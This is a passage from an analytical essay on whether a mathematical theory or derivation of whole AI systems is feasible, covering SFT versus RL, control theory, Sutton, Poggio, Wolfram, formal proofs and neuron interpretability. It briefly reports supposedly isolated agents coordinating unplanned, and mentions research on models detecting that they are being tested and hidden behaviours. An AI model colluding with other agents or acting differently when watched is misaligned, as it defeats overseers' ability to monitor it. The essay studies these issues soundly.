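*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which Ma co-wrote, compares the two kinds of training directly. The researchers further trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that could read text and images, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example solutions, or reinforcement learning (RL). SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so it also has a compression objective.

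One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the test instructions gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. With two queens and two aces, for example, 12 + 12 + 1 − 1 is correct in the test, but a model that still counts queens as 10 gets 20. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model learned to answer with compass directions, but the test required "left" and "right" instead.

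The table gives performance under the new rules after equal amounts of computation. The card game figures are the share of hands solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps.

| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
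| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved performance in every case and SFT reduced it, almost to zero in navigation. RL's gains on cards were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. The gain was about half a point with one attempt and six points with ten. RL also needed some SFT first, because the original model's answers were too disorganised to score. When RL started from a model that had already had too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the new rules.

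The training data may explain much of this effect, which looks like evidence that compression leads to memorising. If face cards count as 10 in every example, the sentence that states the rule never changes, so reading it doesn't help the model predict the solution. A model that ignores the stated rule compresses the data just as well as one that follows it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation, tracing much of SFT's failure to fixed instructions. It reports that varied instructions together with worked reasoning let SFT match or surpass RL on its tests. The explanation is incomplete, because RL training also used only one rule. RL may have done better because it reinforces the model's own answers, which could disturb the model's existing abilities less.

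Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the source and amount of data also matter. SFT generalised as well as RL when both had the same total budget of attempted solutions, and better with a carefully mixed dataset. The original contrast is therefore not a general law about the two objectives. But SFT learned from correct solutions in these experiments, which had to be separated from incorrect ones before training. Code length cannot be used to separate them, because a common mistake may be more predictable than an unusual correct answer and so have a shorter code.

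## Arguments for and against a derivation of whole AI systems

The reasoning of current models comes from pretraining, rewards and outside checkers. Products built on these models add stored notes, web searches and often several copies of a model working together. A derivation of a whole AI system would have to cover all of these parts and the connections between them. Buchanan and colleagues believe that researchers can state even the open problems about higher forms of intelligence precisely enough to study them mathematically, though these problems may still be too hard to solve.

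### What a tractable account would deliver

An account of AI systems is tractable if it meets three conditions:

- Researchers can use it to make predictions before training.
- The predictions hold for large systems as well as small ones.
- They remain true when engineers combine the parts.

Without the first condition, a flexible enough theory could explain any result after the fact.

A tractable account doesn't have to predict every answer a system will give. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is already emerging. They want it to make quantitative predictions, mainly about averages and other coarse quantities, and to specify where it fails. They compare a theory that covers every detail of a network to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use.

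For one narrow problem, researchers can already make predictions that hold at large scale. The best step size for training, called the learning rate, usually falls as a network gets wider. A line of work by Greg Yang and colleagues writes it as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{\,c}$$

and derives the exponent $c$ by requiring that even an infinitely wide network should still change its features during training. If $c$ is −1 and the best rate at a width of 256 is 0.01, for example, the best rate at a width of 8,192 is about 0.0003. Developers can therefore tune a small model cheaply and carry the setting over to a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at practical widths. It also doesn't predict anything about what the large model will learn.

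### The case in three premises

The argument for expecting a derivation of whole systems goes roughly like this:

1. Every ability we want to explain optimises something.
2. Engineers can unroll any method of optimisation into the layers of a network.
3. Once we have explained every part, we have explained the whole.

Ma and colleagues come close to this when they describe feedback as a universally effective way to achieve any measurable objective. They also say their paper offers an overall position and does not try to justify every claim technically.

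The first premise is true, but only trivially. Suppose a robot can face 20 situations, with two possible actions in each. It has about a million possible policies, and every one of them maximises some reward, because we can award a point whenever the robot follows that policy. Writing down this reward takes 20 bits, as many as writing down the policy, so the reward explains nothing. "Reach the exit" is a better explanation if it predicts all 20 choices.

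The premise therefore requires an objective that is much simpler than the behaviour and can be stated in advance. Such objectives exist for storing key-value pairs and for finding a route. Developers usually rely on people's ratings or another trained model to score how useful a conversation is. If a trained model supplies the score, the objective itself consists largely of learned content.

The second premise is close to true for iterative algorithms, but the resulting network may be impractical. Suppose an error surface curves 1,000 times more sharply in one direction than in another. In the worst case, gradient descent with the best fixed step size removes only 0.2% of the remaining distance to the solution at each step. Reducing that distance a hundredfold then takes about 2,300 steps, with one layer for each step. Training can find much faster steps, but the network then becomes less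 faithful to its derivation, as already seen with CRATE.

### Whether explained parts make an explained whole

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose one AI agent writes code and another reviews it. The writer builds on earlier mistakes, so each round of writing doubles the number of errors. If the reviewer then catches 40% of them, each round multiplies the errors by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and after ten rounds there are 6.2 times as many. If the reviewer caught 60%, the factor would be 0.8, and the errors would fall to about a tenth over ten rounds.

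As in the example of the tilting pole, we can't tell from either number alone whether the errors will grow. We also need a theory of the connections, and control theory has one for simple systems. By its small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if the product of its parts' largest amplification factors is less than one.

However, the theorem can fail to give a guarantee even when errors shrink. Suppose one part of a robot's controller doubles position errors and halves speed errors, while another multiplies position errors by 0.4 and speed errors by 1.5. The largest factors are 2 and 1.5, and their product is 3, so the theorem gives no guarantee. But each round shrinks position errors to 0.8 of their size and speed errors to 0.75. Showing this requires knowing which errors each part amplifies, not just by how much.

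Learned parts make both difficulties worse. A language model may give the same answer after someone rewrites a whole paragraph, then a very different one after a single digit changes. Its largest amplification factor is therefore very large, even if it behaves well almost all the time. Ma and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from control theory, that feedback lets a system correct its errors. This is often true, but the writer and reviewer also form a feedback loop, so feedback alone does not guarantee correction.

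Groups of agents raise the same problem. Suppose every agent that receives a message passes it on to each of three others with probability 0.4. Each recipient then passes it to 1.2 others on average, so the message tends to spread. If identical agents have two contacts instead of three, the average is 0.8 and the message dies out. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that a large number of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated in ways nobody had planned.

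Engineers do build reliable systems from parts. The designer of a lamp doesn't need to understand the power station, because the socket supplies a stated voltage as long as the lamp draws less than a stated current. This suggests a weaker third premise: if every part comes with a guarantee, and the connections satisfy the conditions of each guarantee, then some guarantee holds for the whole. This version is sound, but nobody can yet write down a useful guarantee for most learned parts.

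### Structure and computation

The best-known argument against designed structure is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, systems built on human knowledge of the subject lost to methods that relied on search, learning or both. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for instance, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

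According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress later levels off. A simple calculation shows why small experiments can mislead. Suppose a designed network's error is $C^{-0.05}$ and a general network's error is $2C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation relative to a first small test:

| Computation | Designed network | General network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
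| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The designed network outperforms the general one until computation has grown about a million-fold. The value iteration network fits Sutton's pattern on navigation, because it learned fastest but a general network eventually did slightly better. CRATE fits the pattern less well, because it was less accurate than an ordinary transformer even at small sizes.

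Sutton's argument applies to some derivations more than others. He wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity. Rate reduction contains no facts about birds or ships, and gradient ascent is a general method, so a defender could say that white-box derivation is a theory of meta-methods. But the coding rate formula builds in assumptions about the shape of the data, and Sutton lists simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. The derivation of convolutions from shifts is an awkward case for his argument, since he also observes that successful vision networks use convolution and certain invariances.

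Developers can't tell from history which assumptions will hold at larger scale. Simon and colleagues report that, for networks of one type, error usually falls as a power of the computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters. A theory that predicted the exponents in the table would let developers tell which assumptions hold before paying for the computation. But no existing theory reliably predicts those exponents in realistic settings, so developers have to measure them.

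### Most of what matters is learned

Sutton also argues in his essay that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". If so, derivations are seriously limited, because they explain form much better than learned content. Some evidence from Simon and colleagues also suggests that this limitation is serious. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images given the same computation, data and training recipe. In image generation, networks of quite different forms can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. If two forms lead to nearly the same function, deriving one of them explains little about that function.

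The same evidence is encouraging for a theory of learned content, because it suggests that what networks learn depends mainly on the data. Simon and colleagues describe one setting in which researchers can predict the order of learning exactly. Take a network with two layers and no non-linear function, and assume that its starting weights line up with the patterns in the data. Each pattern that links inputs to outputs then has a strength $s$, and the network's estimate $a$ of that strength grows as

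$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

Starting from $a = 0.01$, the network learns half of a pattern of strength 4 after 0.75 units of time, and half of a pattern of strength 1 after 2.30. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones. These learning times are predictions about learned content, made before training from the statistics of the data, but they are still far from a prediction of what a language model will believe about a court case. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of natural data is also needed.

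### Poggio's rival principle

Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, looks for regularity in the function that a network has to learn, while Ma and colleagues look for it in the distribution of the data. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) proposes two principles, sparse compositionality and genericity.

A function is sparsely compositional if one can build it from parts that each take only a few inputs. A table of all the values of a function with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 entries. If 19 parts with two inputs each can compute the function, their tables have only 76 entries in total. Most functions of 20 inputs have no such short description. But every function that a computer can compute efficiently has this structure, because the computer takes a limited number of steps and each step uses only a few values. Poggio and Gabrieli argue that this is why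 deep networks need depth and why they can generalise at all.

Genericity concerns whether gradient descent can find the structure. Consider the product $xy$. Close to the origin, changing either input alone has almost no effect, so the gradient gives little information. If we move the origin by one unit in each direction, the function becomes

$$(x+1)(y+1) = xy + x + y + 1$$

and the terms $x$ and $y$ immediately show which way to go. A generic function doesn't depend on a special choice of origin, so it usually has such simple terms.

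In January 2026, Poggio and Gabrieli called genericity a conjecture and said that sparse compositionality was better established. By March, Poggio's draft *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), which credits Gemini and ChatGPT on its title page, described both principles as "logical inevitabilities". "Conjecture" seems the more accurate description of genericity, because the derivation of genericity assumes that the functions worth learning don't depend on where one puts the origin, which is a claim about the world.

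Sparse compositionality covers reasoning more naturally than rate reduction does, since proofs and programs consist of small steps. But it is less informative, because it implies that a suitable arrangement of parts exists without identifying it, and there may be several. For example, one can add four numbers in pairs and then add the two results, or keep a running total. The fact that addition is compositional doesn't determine which method a trained network uses. The principle also applies to every efficient computer program, so it can't distinguish between most of the systems we would like to compare.

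### Computations with no shorter description

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives a more fundamental reason for doubt. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what they do than to run them. Wolfram argues that training picks out such processes because they happen to give the right results. On this view, we should not expect a general explanation of how a trained system works.

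Wolfram's evidence comes from very small models. In one, a row of coloured cells changes repeatedly according to a rule with 27 entries. He changed one entry at random, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this until the pattern lasted exactly 40 steps. Different runs found different rules, and none had a recognisable mechanism. In a similar test, a person could easily construct a simple solution, but the random search normally found a complicated one. Wolfram compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, which stands even though there is no overall reason for its pattern.

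The comparison may not carry over to large networks. Wolfram's search kept any change that worked and had no bias toward simplicity, whereas gradient descent often seems biased toward simpler functions. Researchers also found a recognisable mechanism in the Sokoban network, though nobody had designed one.

Even when a process is irreducible, its averages may follow a simple law. For example, one process starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111, and the obvious way to find either count is to carry out the steps. Yet the average count over many starting numbers rises quite steadily, by about 24 steps for every tenfold increase in their size. Similarly, physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

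Wolfram accepts this. He says that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, and he mentions the smooth curves that appear in the training of large networks. But he doubts that we will learn what we want to know from these pockets. This doubt seems to me the more serious form of his objection.

A law for the average error can be very accurate and still miss rare events. If one answer in a million is disastrous and its error is higher by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001.

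### Whether theory can keep up

Poggio and Gabrieli place current AI between Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism of 1864. If the comparison holds, engineers could go through many generations of AI before anyone develops a comparable theory. Yu and colleagues derived CRATE in 2023, six years after engineers introduced the transformer. By then, developers were already connecting transformers to search engines and other tools, which the derivation does not cover.

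Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop, and that theories of small pieces can be useful long before a complete theory exists. The rule for carrying learning rates from small to large models is an example. A theory also goes out of date more slowly if it describes something that changes slowly. Developers often rearrange the tools around a model, but they have trained networks by forms of gradient descent for decades.

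They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. In April 2026, they thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory, and they expected human experts to stay involved. AI has since proved VP ≠ VNP and disproved the Jacobian conjecture, so their view of what AI could do alone is less secure than it was. They also argue for building theory because people who oversee AI need an account they can follow themselves, and that reason still applies.

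### What cheap proofs change

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

This could help with combining parts, because proofs of this kind can themselves be combined. If one proof shows that a program never outputs a number above 100, and another shows that a second program works for every input up to 100, then the second program will work on the first one's output. This is the modest version of the third premise, and AI has made it much less work to apply to ordinary software.

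However, each proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and specifications are easy to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a comparable definition of a cat in terms of pixels. Simon and colleagues point out that this difficulty is why people invented deep learning. An instruction such as "give honest advice" is even harder to specify.

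White-box derivations are well suited to proofs by AI because they come with exact statements. Whether a layer lowers the coding rate for every input within some range is a well-defined mathematical problem, and AI may be able to settle many such problems quickly. It might also extend the theorem on closed-loop transcription from flat to curved data. But a proof doesn't establish its own assumptions. For example, a proof that assumes classes lie on separate subspaces doesn't show that photographs of birds and ships do.

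Cheap theory doesn't necessarily win the race with engineering either, since the same AI models also help people to design new systems.

### Ordinary neurons may be readable

Part of the appeal of white-box derivation is the belief that people can't understand networks developed by trial and error. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find some of the best-known evidence for it, including a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they have too few neurons to give each concept its own.

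Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata argues that neurons usually grow from one use into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

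Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

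The most relevant result for white-box derivation comes from InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Engineers had made these changes to help deep layers learn better, so the network became interpretable without anyone deriving it from an objective.

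Shone and Dunlap (2026) soon found related evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on inputs that look arbitrary, but its effect is simply to add the name "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

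In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a large model made up of many sub-networks. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the sub-networks in use for each token raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. Individual neurons may be readable at every size, but larger models have more of them to read.

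Not everyone accepts the findings. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, because we can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer. Even if we understood 97% of neurons, there would be only a 5% chance that we understood all the neurons in a calculation that passes through 100 picked at random.

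Plausible descriptions can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They point out that several popular interpretability methods similarly produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Researchers should therefore compare any description with what the same method produces for such a network, and check whether the description predicts what happens when they change the neuron it describes.

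If the findings hold up, they weaken one reason for deriving networks, since an ordinary network would already have readable parts. But they don't provide knowledge before training, as a derivation is meant to. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original aims of this research was to anticipate problems in models not yet built. A catalogue of neurons in existing models could still give theorists many more facts to explain, much as naturalists' collections did for evolutionary theorists.

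### Whether full understanding is the right target

Some interpretability researchers have given up on complete explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why the team he leads at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses tasks related to a specific safety goal and measures progress on current models. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

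This view requires much less than tractability. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests needs a detector that works, and can measure how often it fails. The neuron findings also fit this approach. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

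*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this approach, arguing that researchers who have to beat simpler methods on a benchmark will keep whatever raises the score, whether or not it adds to understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post that set out the approach, doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. That is a fair point about basic research, but the same argument would justify nearly any theory, including many that led nowhere.

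Testing and derivation serve different purposes, so they compete mostly for researchers' time. Tests are the better guide when developers can examine a model under the conditions in which people will use it, but they are unreliable for rare events. A model that passes 1,000 independent tests could still fail about 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. Tests also provide little information about combinations of agents that nobody has tried. Developers need some theory for those cases, though a proven limit on what one part can do may be more useful than a derivation of every layer.
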